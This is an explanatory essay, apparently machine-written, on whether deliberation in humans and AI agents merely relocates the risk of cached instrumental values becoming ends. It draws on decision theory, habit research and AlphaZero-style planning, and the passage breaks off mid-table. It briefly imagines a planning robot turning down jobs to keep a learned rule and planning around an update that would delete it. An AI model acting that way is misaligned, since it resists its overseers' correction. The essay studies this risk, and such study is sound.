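# The regress argument that deliberation only relocates cached instrumental values to a higher level

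## What does the argument claim?

The regress argument about cached instrumental values concerns agents, human or artificial, that come to pursue a means as though it were an end. For example, someone might set out to get rich in order to live well and, after decades of work, care only about the money. Deliberation seems to guard against this, because an agent that reconsiders what its means are good for at each choice should drop a means that no longer serves a purpose, while an agent that relies on stored habits and valuations may keep pursuing it.

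The regress argument challenges the hope that deliberation can keep instrumental values from turning into ends. Thinking takes time and effort, so a deliberating agent has to settle when to think, for how long, about what and by which method. In practice it relies on stored rules for this. Those rules also started out as means, and they might become ends too. If so, deliberation moves the danger up a level without removing it. No single text seems to set out the whole argument, so the seven-step version below is reconstructed from philosophy, the psychology of habit and writing on AI safety.

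### Means and ends

An agent values something instrumentally when it wants the thing for what it leads to, and terminally when it wants the thing for its own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives the example of someone whose sister has pneumonia. This person wants to give her penicillin only because it cures pneumonia, and would fight to keep the drug away from her if they expected it to kill her. Their wish for her to live does not depend on what her survival would lead to.

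The essay then builds a simple decision system from four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a conditional probability function that gives the chance of each outcome under each action. The expected utility of an action A is

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O,

and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Let the sister's survival count 1 and her death 0, and let penicillin raise her chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.9. Giving the drug then scores 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility to actions, and the system has no operation that converts an expected utility into a utility. Penicillin never acquires a worth of its own.

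Instrumental value has no role in this bare system, because actions lead directly to outcomes. It becomes useful when the agent has to plan through intermediate events. If a state B leads to a wanted state C no matter how B came about, the agent can save work by looking only for a way to reach B. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as a shortcut of this kind, which the agent should discard wherever B stops leading to C. But the shortcut saves work only if the agent does not recheck it every time.

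Terminalization occurs when an agent comes to pursue for its own sake something it first valued as a means. *Subgoal Stomp*, a LessWrong wiki entry, gives two older names for it, "subgoal stomp" and "goal displacement", and distinguishes a shift in the agent's own goals from a designer's mistake of giving the agent a subgoal as if it were the final goal. The regress argument is about the shift, but the mistake has a cleaner mathematical treatment.

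Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a world with three states: a common state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state. Suppose a faulty reward function gives the stepping stone a reward of M/20. If leaving the common state takes a hundred steps on average, a full circuit yields roughly M/100 per step, while staying on the stepping stone yields M/20 per step. An agent that maximizes the faulty reward therefore stays there and does as badly as possible by the true reward. The paper proves that any fixed degree of confusion between a state's own reward and the value of what it leads to, however slight, has this effect once M is large enough and the common state slow enough to leave. The theorem shows that a small error of this type can do great harm.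 It does not show that agents terminalize their own means, because the error in the example is in the reward function rather than in anything the agent stored for itself.

### Stored values and fresh calculation

Caching means storing the result of past learning or computation for later use. Recomputation, or deliberation, means working out at the moment of choice what an action will lead to and what that outcome is worth. Neuroscientists draw the same contrast between model-free and model-based control. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews several decades of experiments on it.

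A standard model-free method is temporal-difference learning. Each time the agent moves from a state s to a next state s′ and receives a reward r, it adjusts its stored value V(s):

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment and γ the weight of later rewards. The bracket compares what the agent expected from s with the reward it has just received plus what it now expects from s′. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from a reward to the events that precede it, until even a state that gives no reward itself has a high value. The agent stores only this value, not which outcome produced it. Dolan and Dayan explain that such values reflect past utilities and that only direct experience can update them. Information that the outcome has become worthless does not change them.

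A model-based agent builds a tree of possible futures and values each outcome by what it is worth now, so its choices adapt immediately when that worth changes. This requires a lot of computation, since the tree soon becomes too large for any realistic memory as the agent looks further ahead.

In machine learning the corresponding terms are direct and amortized optimization. Given a situation x, a direct optimizer searches at the moment of choice for the action a with the best estimated result R(x, a). An amortized optimizer instead evaluates f(x), a function fitted during training to past situations and good answers. With more computing time, a direct optimizer can find actions unlike any it took before, while an amortized optimizer depends on how well f generalizes from old cases to new ones. A chess program that searches needs the rules and a great deal of computing power, whereas one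 that relies on trained pattern recognition needs millions of games. Many systems combine the two, using learned estimates to guide a search.

Agents cache instrumental values because deliberation takes effort. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) found that turning on the reasoning mode of GPT-5.4-mini multiplied the text it generated per task by 3.0 to 5.1 across four benchmarks, and this extra work recurs with every task. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes such reasoning as "un-amortized inference" and treats a short correct answer from a well-trained model as deliberation cached in advance, though it offers this as an analogy and not as the technical sense of the term. Caching can therefore be rational when the effort a habit saves outweighs the opportunities it misses.

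### The devaluation test

Psychologists use a devaluation test to distinguish stored values from fresh calculation. They make an outcome worthless and see whether the behaviour that used to produce it continues. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a classic experiment by Adams, who trained rats to press a lever for food and then, with the lever out of reach, paired the food with illness. When the lever returned, the extensively trained rats kept pressing it, while the moderately trained rats did not.

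Such tests normally run without any food. If pressing still produced the food, a rat could learn by direct experience that pressing now led to something nasty, and the stored value of pressing would fall. Without the food, the rat's behaviour depends on what it learned before the test. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which Tricomi and colleagues found the same split in people. Those with little training responded to the change in the outcome's worth, while those with extensive training did not.

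However, failing a devaluation test is not enough to show terminalization. The overtrained rat may press because the sight of the lever triggers the movement, without wanting to press in any richer sense. A creature for which lever-pressing had become an end would presumably also look for levers, or work to get back to one.

### A delivery robot

Imagine a robot that delivers parcels around a large office complex. Its engineers trained it by trial and error, rewarding each delivery, when the complex had a single charging dock in the basement. A robot with a flat battery delivered nothing, so training attached a high stored value to the state "battery full", although nobody ever rewarded charging. Saying that the robot prizes a full battery means only that this state has a high number attached to it and that the number guides the robot's behaviour.

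Later the owners fit a charging pad at every delivery point. Starting with a full battery no longer allows any extra deliveries, yet the robot still goes down to the basement to charge before each trip. Experience could in principle correct this, but a robot that always charges first never finds out how it would have done setting off at half charge, so it never gets the evidence against its stored value. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) applies the same contrast from psychology to robotics: habitual control often becomes insensitive to changes in an outcome's value, whereas goal-directed control withholds an action once its predicted outcome is no longer valued.

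A second robot plans its trips and keeps no stored value for a full battery. Before each trip, it simulates routes, predicts the deliveries each would allow and picks the best. It cannot simulate every route, so it guides its search with rules it learned in training, such as "think about charging first" and "drop any route that leaves charge below 30%". With one dock in the basement, these rules prevented a lot of wasted simulation.

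Suppose that after the refit the quickest route to a customer takes 12 minutes and ends at 22% charge, right beside a new pad. Another route, through the basement, takes 31 minutes. The 30% rule eliminates the quick route before the planner evaluates it, and the planner correctly picks the basement route as the best one left. It therefore takes the slower route even though its predictions are accurate and its only goal is deliveries.

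Object-level choices are about what to do in the world, such as which corridor to take, while meta-level choices are about what to compute before acting. The robot's two rules are meta-heuristics, which are cached rules for deciding whether to deliberate, for how long, about what, or by which method.

### The seven steps

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Deliberation is finite, so something settles whether an agent deliberates, for how long, about what and by which method.
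2. The agent either computes the answer to each of these questions or draws on a cached one.
3. Computing the answer is itself deliberation, so the same questions arise one level up.
4. The chain of questions must end.
5. It ends in cached procedures.
6. Cached procedures can terminalize.
7. Deliberation therefore relocates the risk of terminalization and does not remove it.

Steps 1 to 4, which say that thinking about how to think has to stop somewhere, have a well-known ancestor. In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that if every intelligent act required an earlier act of intelligent reflection, no intelligent act could ever begin, just as nobody could borrow money if nobody had any. A standard reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out, is that people often put knowledge to use automatically. A driver who brakes at a red light need not first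 set about contemplating the proposition that the light is red. As a defence of the theory that Ryle was attacking, this may well succeed. But it halts the regress by granting that some intelligent activity rests on processes that nobody deliberates about, and step 4 needs no more than that. (Decision theorists have a formal version of the problem, about deciding how to decide.)

Engineers run into the same obstacle. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a method for setting how much computation a language model uses on each question. Finding the ideal budget for a new question would require running the computation that the budget is meant to limit. The method therefore computes ideal budgets for a set of training questions in advance, then trains a small classifier to predict the budget for a new question from features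 that take little computation to obtain. That classifier is a meta-heuristic in the sense above.

### The case for the planner

On the opposing view, an agent that recomputes the value of each means has no cached values to relocate. Yudkowsky imagines wanting chocolate, which requires driving to the supermarket, and so getting into the car and having the keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he takes the keys back out of his pocket and no longer has a reason to open the car door. *Lost Purposes* (2007), a companion essay, makes the general point that subgoals are by-products of beliefs about what leads to what, and that there is no expected utility without utility. An agent that derives the value of a means from its consequences at every choice cannot go on valuing the means once those consequences are gone, because it never stored that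 value separately.

This reasoning extends to rules about thinking. The 30% cut-off is a means of making good plans with little effort. An agent that can reason about routes may also be able to reason about its cut-off, see that the new pads have made it pointless, and drop it as the driver drops the keys. It has a motive to do so, since every visit to the basement means fewer deliveries. It doesn't have to check all its rules before each choice; a review after a run of poor results might be enough. If an outdated rule does survive for a while, the agent plans clumsily but still has the right goal, which is much less worrying than planning competently for the wrong one.

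Yudkowsky disagrees with the argument less than he first appears to, because he accepts that efficient agents need shortcuts and must sometimes "toss away the cached value" and compute the real one. His view requires the agent to notice when a shortcut has stopped working. To notice this, the agent needs either a stored cue or a computation that something has to trigger, so step 2 of the argument applies again.

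His confidence also applies mainly to plans that people devised themselves. In *Lost Purposes*, he argues that large organizations do lose their purposes, because they can reward only what they can measure today. Similarly, a swordfighter who learned the art from someone else may not know why to parry at a given moment or when the rule has exceptions. Like that swordfighter, the planning robot follows a rule without knowing the reason for it, since it applies a cut-off that made sense in training but has no record of why.

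### Where the dispute lies

Steps 1 to 4 leave fairly little to quarrel over. The last three steps are another matter.

According to step 5, the chain ends in cached procedures, but this does not follow from the fact that it ends. A timer, a coin toss or a person operating a switch could end it. So could a rule built in by engineers or evolution, which the agent never learned as a means to anything. Such a rule may serve the agent badly, but it is not a cached instrumental value of the agent's own. How much real deliberation rests on learned rules is therefore an empirical question. In *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016), Brian Weatherson argues that a good deal is in place before people start weighing options. No wit can survey every possible reply, so a good reply depends on a good shortlist, and producing the shortlist is a skill. His invented character Alice has spent heavily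 on video equipment that does not work. She knows that money already spent is no reason to keep the equipment, but she cannot stop attending to it. Her case counts both for and against the argument, because her knowledge fails to correct what she thinks about, yet she does eventually buy the new system, though later than she should have.

Step 6, that cached procedures can terminalize, depends on the difference between a rule that persists and a rule that the agent pursues. If the planning robot merely keeps applying its 30% cut-off, it has a bad habit. If it began turning down jobs so as to stay above 30%, or planned around a software update that would delete the cut-off, it would start to make sense to call the cut-off an end. Richard Ngo, in *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused*, gives some reason to expect such changes. He suggests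 that people begin with a few early values and develop strategies for achieving them, which "become crystallized" and give rise to further strategies. He compares this to evolution, where later genes come to depend on earlier ones, so that replacing an early gene would break too much. This account is conjecture, and there are counterexamples, since plenty of people do a job for thirty years without ever coming to love it. It also blurs the distinction between persisting and being pursued, because if ends are just strategies that have become hard to replace, terminalization is a matter of degree.

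As for step 7, a risk can move and shrink at the same time. The 30% cut-off affects only routes that would run the battery low, while a stored value for a full battery influences every trip. However, a rule like "think about charging first" applies to any task the robot takes on, and a route that the planner discards unexamined does not appear in the list of options it compared, where someone checking its reasoning would naturally look. "Relocates and does not remove" is true whether the remaining risk is nearly as large as before or too small to matter, and the first six steps do not establish which.

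## Why must deciding how to decide stop somewhere, and what does it stop in?

Thinking takes time and effort, so a sensible agent first considers whether it is worth doing, but that also requires thinking. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, noticed this difficulty in the 1950s. He thought it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act that a person has to choose, but suspected that any formal attempt to do so would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". The first five steps of the regress argument depend on whether he was right, and on what stops the thinking in agents that do act.

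### Savage's problem

*The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) discusses Savage's 1967 example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from what they already know, so under standard expected utility theory they should bet on the correct one, which means computing it. That is bad advice if the prize isn't worth the effort of computing the digit. An obvious repair is to subtract the effort of thinking from the payoff.

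*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) sets out what happens next. Let U(p) be the worth of a policy p and C(p) the cost of evaluating it. The repaired theory tells the agent to maximize

U′(p) = U(p) − C(p).

Calculating U′ for the policies also has a cost, C′(p), so the agent should maximize U″(p) = U′(p) − C′(p) instead. The same reasoning applies to U″, and it doesn't specify a level at which to stop.

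Herbert Simon described a way of choosing that avoids most of this arithmetic. A "satisficer" sets a standard, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) gives the example of someone booking a hotel for a conference who wants a room under $150, within five miles, with three stars and a continental breakfast. This person doesn't have to compare every hotel or ask whether one more search would be worthwhile. But they still need a standard, an order in which to search, and a policy on lowering the standard if no hotel meets it. People often deliberate about these too, so satisficing doesn't end the regress.

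A scientist might spend ten minutes with a pencil deciding whether to run an exact calculation or an approximate one, either of which will occupy a computer for hours. The philosopher Ian Hacking advised Savage to ignore the ten minutes. This is reasonable for the scientist, but as Icard points out, it assumes that the last layer of thinking takes little time, and an agent that can always add another layer has no general guarantee of that.

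The chain has to end because the agent has limited time and actual computations have a minimum duration. If each computation takes at least δ seconds and the agent must act within T seconds, it can perform at most T/δ of them one after another. Without a minimum duration, infinitely many thoughts could fit into two seconds if the first took one second and each later thought took half as long as the one before. Steps 1 and 4 rely only on the T/δ limit.

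### Lipman's infinite hierarchy

Economists often assume that people with limited rationality still choose the best decision procedure, given the time and effort that thinking takes. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether this is a contradiction, since people who choose actions imperfectly because choosing is hard would seem likely to choose procedures imperfectly too.

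Suppose a person can take $100 or a mystery payment, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The number is written in front of them, so in one sense they have all the information they need, but they do not know whether it is prime. Lipman treats this as ordinary uncertainty about the state of the world, except that some of the states the person considers possible are logically impossible. The person can rule those out by computing.

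Lipman then builds the model in stages, starting with the set of actions, D₀, and the person's uncertainty about them. The next set, D₁, adds every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, such as testing the number on a calculator. But the person may not know whether the calculator can handle 500 digits, so D₂ adds ways of finding that out, and so on. Lipman looks for a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every available way of resolving the uncertainty about its own members, so another round adds nothing.

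Combining all the finite levels does not generally produce a fixed point. Consider a procedure that performs a computation from the lowest level, then one from the next, and keeps moving up for as long as it runs. Because it draws on every finite level, it becomes available only once they have all been combined, and it adds new uncertainty. Lipman therefore continues the construction using the transfinite ordinals, which number the positions after all the finite ones. He proves that a long enough sequence always reaches a fixed point. The ordinary infinite sequence is enough under stricter assumptions, for instance when procedures have a bounded number of steps and each computation has finitely many possible results and bears on finitely many parts of the uncertainty.

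This lets economists assume without contradiction that a person picks what looks best from the final set. It does not show how anyone could think infinitely many thoughts, and Lipman says explicitly that the modeller, not the person being modelled, works through the hierarchy. The proof is also non-constructive, so it shows that a suitable set exists but not how to build it.

The model's starting point matters most for the regress argument. Before any computing, the person already has a perception of how good each option is, which Lipman calls "gut-level", and acts on whatever looks best by that perception. So even when the hierarchy closes, the choice rests on an appraisal that the person did not work out. This resembles step 5, except that Lipman takes these perceptions as given and calls their origin a hard open problem. They might come from learning, from evolution or from no particular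 source. He also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so some doubt about how one is deciding always remains.

### When is it reasonable to stop?

An agent can stop thinking because it runs out of time or falls asleep. Philosophers want to know what would make stopping rational, and Thorstad sorts the traditional answers into two groups.

The "way of weakening" lowers the standard, so that an action need only be good enough. Jon Elster argued that the agent should at some level stop deliberating and satisfice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), a proposal for resource-limited reasoners in AI, likewise accepts a less than optimal choice at the highest level, and questions whether "optimal" means much when the analysis could always go further. Thorstad replies that an agent that acts without further thought has no guarantee of acting even satisfactorily, and that saying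 it may stop at some level assumes the conclusion that needed an argument. He also thinks the lower standard permits too much. It would let a homeowner turn down a higher offer that involved no delay or risk, just because a lower one was good enough.

On the "way of indirection", an action is rational if a rational procedure produced it, which is how Simon defined procedural rationality. One way to apply this to the regress is to find the best option at something like Lipman's fixed point and count everything that follows from it as rational. Another is to find a level beyond which further deliberation would always lead to the same action.

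Thorstad objects to indirection using a well-known puzzle, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They tend to answer more slowly and with less confidence than on similar puzzles where the quick answer is correct, which suggests that they are monitoring their own thinking. Nobody can double-check every quick answer, so a good policy on checking will let some mistakes through. Thorstad wants to say that these people may manage their thinking rationally and still reach an irrational answer. Indirection rules this out, because on that view an answer is rational if it comes from a rational policy.

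His own proposal, "level separation", is to judge each level directly, by a maximizing standard. A hotel booking is rational if no other booking has higher expected utility, and satisficing is a rational way to choose the hotel if no other method does better after accounting for effort. These are separate questions, and they arise only at levels where people have real options, which on many views means the first few. At the twelfth level, the best option may be to do nothing. Even when people decide how to think, they may rely largely on feelings of ease or error and form few explicit beliefs about their own reasoning.

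Level separation is a theory of how to assess agents, so it does not identify the mechanism that stops their deliberation. But it does guard against the mistake, in applying the regress argument, of taking a bad decision by itself as a sign that a rule about when to think has turned into an end. Even the best available rule can sometimes produce a bad decision.

A less demanding condition lets an agent stop once further deliberation is no longer clearly better than one of the acts already open to it. The agent doesn't have to prove that stopping is best, but it still needs some way of telling when the condition holds, and it cannot always pause to work that out. Icard makes the general point with the example of a driver speeding towards a fork in the road. If the correct decision theory sometimes recommends acting without deliberation, and consulting the theory is a form of deliberation,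 then an agent sometimes has to do what the theory recommends without consulting it.

### What one more thought is worth

Decision theorists have a measure of when thinking pays, borrowed from the theory of experiments. Let c be a possible computation, o one of its possible results, and U(a) the utility of an action a. The value of computation is

VOC(c) = Σ P(o) · max E[U(a) | o] − max E[U(a)] − cost(c),

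where the sum runs over the possible results and each maximum is over the available actions. The first term is what the agent can expect if it thinks and then takes the action that looks best in the light of the result. The second is what it can expect if it acts now. A thought that could not change the choice has no benefit, however interesting the result. Russell and Wefald's rule, as *Cognitive Friction* (2026) summarizes it, is to keep computing only until the cost outweighs the expected gain.

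For example, suppose an agent's current option is worth 10, and a thought that uses up 1 unit of value has a 0.3 chance of revealing an option worth 15. The expected value of the agent's best option after thinking is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.5. Subtracting the 10 it already has and the 1 used up by thinking leaves a value of computation of 0.5, so the thought is worth having.

The agent's figure of 0.3 may have come from experience with similar problems. Checking it can leave the agent worse off. Suppose the agent spends 0.6 on re-deriving the figure and gets 0.3 again. It then has the thought as planned, and its expected net gain is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. It would have done better to take the option worth 10 without thinking at all.

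Checking may still have been reasonable. The thought is worth having only if its chance of success is above 0.2, so a check is useful only if it might lower the estimate below 0.2. If the agent suspects that the true figure is either 0.25 or 0.35, no likely result would change what it does, and the 0.6 is wasted. But if it suspects that the thought is either certain to succeed, with probability 0.3, or certain to fail, with probability 0.7, a conclusive check would save it from a pointless thought seven times out of ten. This saves 0.7 on average, slightly more than the 0.6 the check uses.

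Both suspicions are compatible with an overall estimate of 0.3, so to know whether re-deriving the figure is worthwhile, the agent needs a further estimate of how the 0.3 might be wrong. It could then ask whether to check that estimate too. With an overall estimate of 0.3, no check on it can save more than 0.7 on average, so without estimating anything else, the agent can refuse any check that uses up more than that. This bound doesn't settle whether to run a check that uses up 0.6.

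### Why the higher-level problem may be no easier

The formula above calculates the value of one computation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards, but computations are often useful only together. If someone has to work out both halves of a safe's combination, either half is useless on its own. An agent that valued one step at a time would never start, however much money was in the safe.

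To avoid this, the agent has to plan its thinking as it plans its actions. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the standard formal version, a meta-level Markov decision process. Its states are states of knowledge, its actions are computations, and its reward is the quality of the eventual decision minus a penalty for the computation used to reach it. The value of exploring one branch of a decision tree depends on which other branches the agent will explore later. Even an agent choosing between only five routes, with twenty possible computations and time for five, has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, ordered sequences to consider, before it allows for the different results each computation might give.

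Clever methods can avoid listing every sequence, but they only help so much. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* derives hardness results for three metareasoning problems. In the first, an agent must divide its thinking time among several tasks, each of which it solves with a method that can be interrupted at any point. In the second, it must divide its efforts among the actions it might take. In the third, it has a limited number of investigations to find out what state the world is in. The hardness results mean that each problem is at least as difficult as a class of problems for which no known method stays fast as they grow. Managing one's thinking optimally can thus be harder than the decision it was meant to simplify. These results concern worst cases and exact solutions, so they don't rule out rough methods that usually work.

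One response is to choose the agent's way of deciding in advance. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* warns that finding the right deliberation for each decision may take an extreme amount of computation. It proposes bounded optimality instead, which means finding the program that would do best on a given machine across the situations it will meet. The paper compares this to the move in ethics from judging individual acts to judging general rules. A designer or a training process searches for the program, and the agent then simply runs it.

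Learned strategy selection applies the same idea to choosing between ways of thinking. The agent has several methods and sees a few easily detected features of a new problem, x. For each method s, it has learned to predict the quality of the answer, q(s, x), and the time required, t(s, x). With λ as the price of time, it uses the method with the highest

q(s, x) − λ · t(s, x).

Afterwards the agent compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the prediction. It no longer works out how well a method will do on this problem, because it uses the stored prediction instead. The 0.3 in the earlier example could be such a prediction.

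A very simple rule for choosing how to decide can improve performance. Icard describes a sorting program that uses the length of a list to pick one of three standard methods, and runs faster than any of the three alone. He also ran a simulation in which artificial agents made decisions by drawing samples from a small probabilistic model, losing points for each sample. Seven agents each drew a fixed number of samples, between one and nine. An eighth looked up the number in a short table, which prescribed a single sample when the penalty per sample was large and up to fifteen when it was small. Over 100,000 runs, the best of the fixed agents averaged 67.4 points and the eighth averaged 68.5, even though it lost as many points for consulting the table as for drawing one extra sample.

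### Five ways for the chain to end

Icard wrote that table himself. His eighth agent followed a rule for how much to think, without deliberating about the rule or having learned it. This is a working example of the built-in rule that step 5 leaves out. There are at least five ways for the planning robot in the delivery example to stop simulating routes and set off.

| Ending | What makes the robot set off | What it has stored from past experience |
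|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired rule | An engineer's instruction to simulate fifty routes and then go | Nothing |
| Learned policy | A trained network that takes in the job and outputs "simulate" or "go" | A response to each kind of job, with no figure for what simulating is worth |
| Learned value estimate | A prediction that another simulated route would save less time than it takes | A figure for what simulating is worth |
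| Outside budget | A dispatch system that takes the best route found within two seconds | Nothing |
| Fixed point | More thought about how to plan would leave the plan unchanged | Nothing that the ending itself requires |

The agent in *When to Plan* (2026) uses a learned policy to choose, over the course of a task, among decision rules that require different amounts of computation. Icard cites an example of a learned value estimate, Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello, which used experience to estimate how much different kinds of search step would help. It was thirteen times as efficient as the standard search method.

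A stored value estimate and a policy are easy to confuse as stopping points, since both come from training and may produce the same behaviour for years. Their behaviour can differ when circumstances change. Suppose a delivery suddenly becomes urgent, so that each second of delay does more harm. A robot with a value estimate compares the stored value of planning with the greater harm from delay and sets off sooner. A robot with only a policy may carry on as before, unless its training included urgent jobs. But if the new charging pads make long simulations pointless, both robots will keep simulating too much until further experience corrects them, because the estimate and the policy are both out of date.

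An outside budget sets how long the robot thinks but not what it thinks about, so it could spend both its seconds on routes through the basement. A real agent will therefore usually combine several ways of ending the regress, perhaps using a clock to set the total time and a learned habit to choose what to consider first.

The fixed point differs from the other endings because an agent that reaches one can go on deliberating, even though more thinking would change nothing. To stop, the agent also needs either a proof that it has reached the fixed point, like the refusal of any check costing more than 0.7, or one of the other endings.

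A simple check can end deliberation at any level. Icard sketches an agent that runs such a check before every step. The check takes little computation and has only two results, "think" and "act". When the result is "think", the agent can consider anything, including how to deliberate or how to decide how to deliberate, and then the check runs again. When the result is "act", the agent stops deliberating and acts. Icard suggests that the check works like a reflex and responds to a few simple cues, such as how much is at stake. Dewey and Wiener had earlier suggested something similar, with immediate action as the default and reflection starting only when an alarm goes off.

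### How much of step 5 survives

The regress does prove that whenever an agent with limited time acts on deliberation, it has used some procedure that it was not deliberating about at that moment. Better reasoning cannot remove this, because it also has to start and stop somewhere.

The procedure that ends the regress need not store a value or come from reward, as the outside budget and the hard-wired rule show. Such cases are missing from step 2 of the argument, which is that an agent must either compute an answer or draw on a cached one.

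The regress also leaves open whether the agent can revise the procedure. Something goes unexamined in every episode of thought, but this doesn't imply that the same thing goes unexamined every time. An agent that stops on a hunch today might examine that hunch tomorrow, relying on other procedures while it does so.

A defender of the argument still has a good practical case that capable agents will mostly have learned endings. The table in Icard's simulation worked because its thresholds suited the range of sampling costs that the agents faced. An engineer who knows that range can write the thresholds down, but an agent that moves between many kinds of task needs different thresholds for each, and the obvious way to get them is from experience. When the higher-level problem is too hard to solve anew each time, a stored prediction is often the best thing available. Step 5 is therefore plausible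 as a generalization about capable agents in varied surroundings, though only evidence about how such agents work can confirm it.

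## Which parts of a planner's deliberation are cached, and how much do they matter?

AlphaZero is a useful test case for the regress argument because its designers have described each part of its deliberation. The program, from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that it lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero made up for this by concentrating on moves it had learned in training to rate as promising.

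### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a series of simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a path through the tree of possible moves until it reaches a position the program has not yet examined, called a leaf. A neural network then produces a policy, which gives each possible move from the leaf a probability, and a leaf value, which estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program keeps the probabilities for later simulations that pass through the same position, and adds the leaf value to a running average for every move on the path. When the simulations end, it plays the move it has tried most often.

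The rule for choosing a path balances moves that have done well so far against moves that have had few tries. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule in full for MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game instead of starting with the rules. At each position, the program follows the move a with the highest

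Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value the search has found so far after move a, P(a) is the probability the network assigns to the move, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves at that position. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly with N.

Training therefore supplies two parts of the deliberation, the move probabilities and the leaf values. Engineers wrote the other two, the formula that spreads the search over branches and the rule for stopping. AlphaZero stopped after 800 simulations per move during training and after a minute per move in the matches against Stockfish. Step 5 of the regress argument says that the chain of questions ends in cached procedures. AlphaZero does not fully fit this step because it never learned how long to think. The step better describes how AlphaZero chooses what to think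 about, which depends heavily on the learned probabilities.

### Why leaf values matter less as lookahead gets deeper

Suppose a planner has an exact model of its surroundings and tries every possible sequence of n actions. It adds up the rewards along each sequence, discounting a reward t steps away by γᵗ, and then adds the leaf value of the final state, discounted by γⁿ. (People may plan in a similar way, looking a few steps ahead and relying on habit for the rest.)

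Suppose every leaf value is wrong by at most e. The model's rewards are correct, so the only error in a sequence's total comes from its leaf value, and this error is at most γⁿe. The highest total, which is the planner's estimate of how well it can do from its current state, is therefore also off by at most γⁿe. With γ = 0.9 and e = 10, this limit is 10 without any lookahead, 5.9 at depth 5, 3.5 at depth 10 and 1.2 at depth 20.

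The planner can still choose badly if it overrates one option and underrates another. It is certain to pick the better of the two only if their true values differ by more than 2γⁿe. For a gap of 8, nine steps of lookahead are enough, since 2 × 0.9⁹ × 10 is about 7.7. The same reasoning explains a result in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024). With finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, a planner that looks far enough ahead acts optimally however wrong its leaf values are. This is because there is a smallest gap between a best action and a worse one, and at some depth the discounted leaf errors are too small to make the planner prefer the worse action.

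Small losses can add up when a planner makes many choices in a row. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, derive a bound on the total loss of a planner that looks n steps ahead, takes one step and then plans again. With an exact model, the loss is at most

(2γⁿe + p) / (1 − γⁿ),

where p is the loss from searching imperfectly, for example by overlooking the best sequence. If the search is perfect, then with the same figures as before the bound is 180 at depth 1, 28.8 at depth 5, 10.7 at depth 10 and 2.8 at depth 20. But if p is 8, the bound stays above 8 however far ahead the planner looks. These are worst cases. Bertsekas shows that when the stored values are already close to correct, the loss shrinks with the square of their error, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

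The calculation relies on discounting. Schrittwieser and colleagues used γ = 1 for board games, so γⁿe equals e at every depth. For Atari games they used γ = 0.997, so the planner would have to look 231 steps ahead to halve the limit. Lookahead helps in chess for other reasons. Some simulations reach the end of the game, and AlphaZero then uses the actual result instead of a leaf value. It also averages many leaf values, so their errors tend to cancel out. According to Silver and colleagues, Stockfish's search method instead passes the largest errors up to the root.

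Longer plans can also reduce how often an agent relies on its stored values. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) compares short and long plans without discounting. If the stored values are off by at most e, an agent that looks only one step ahead can lose up to 2e at each step, or 2Ne over N steps. An agent that scores the whole N-step path at once uses the stored values only at the end, so it loses at most 2e from their error. The paper's own method can lose performance in another way, so it is not always better than looking one step ahead.

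However, deeper lookahead makes the planner more dependent on its model, and a learned model's errors build up with each simulated step. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, gave trained MuZero agents 625 simulations per move instead of their usual 10 to 50. The median score fell by 4.7 percentage points, possibly because of these accumulated errors.

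### Why a deleted route stays deleted

Deeper lookahead does not restore routes that the delivery robot's 30% battery rule excludes. Suppose the rule excludes a quick route worth 20 and leaves a basement route worth 12. Looking further ahead gives the robot a more accurate estimate of the basement route's value, but it still loses 8 because it never considers the quick route.

| Depth of lookahead | Largest error from leaf values (γ = 0.9, e = 10) | Loss from deleting the best route |
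|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 8 |
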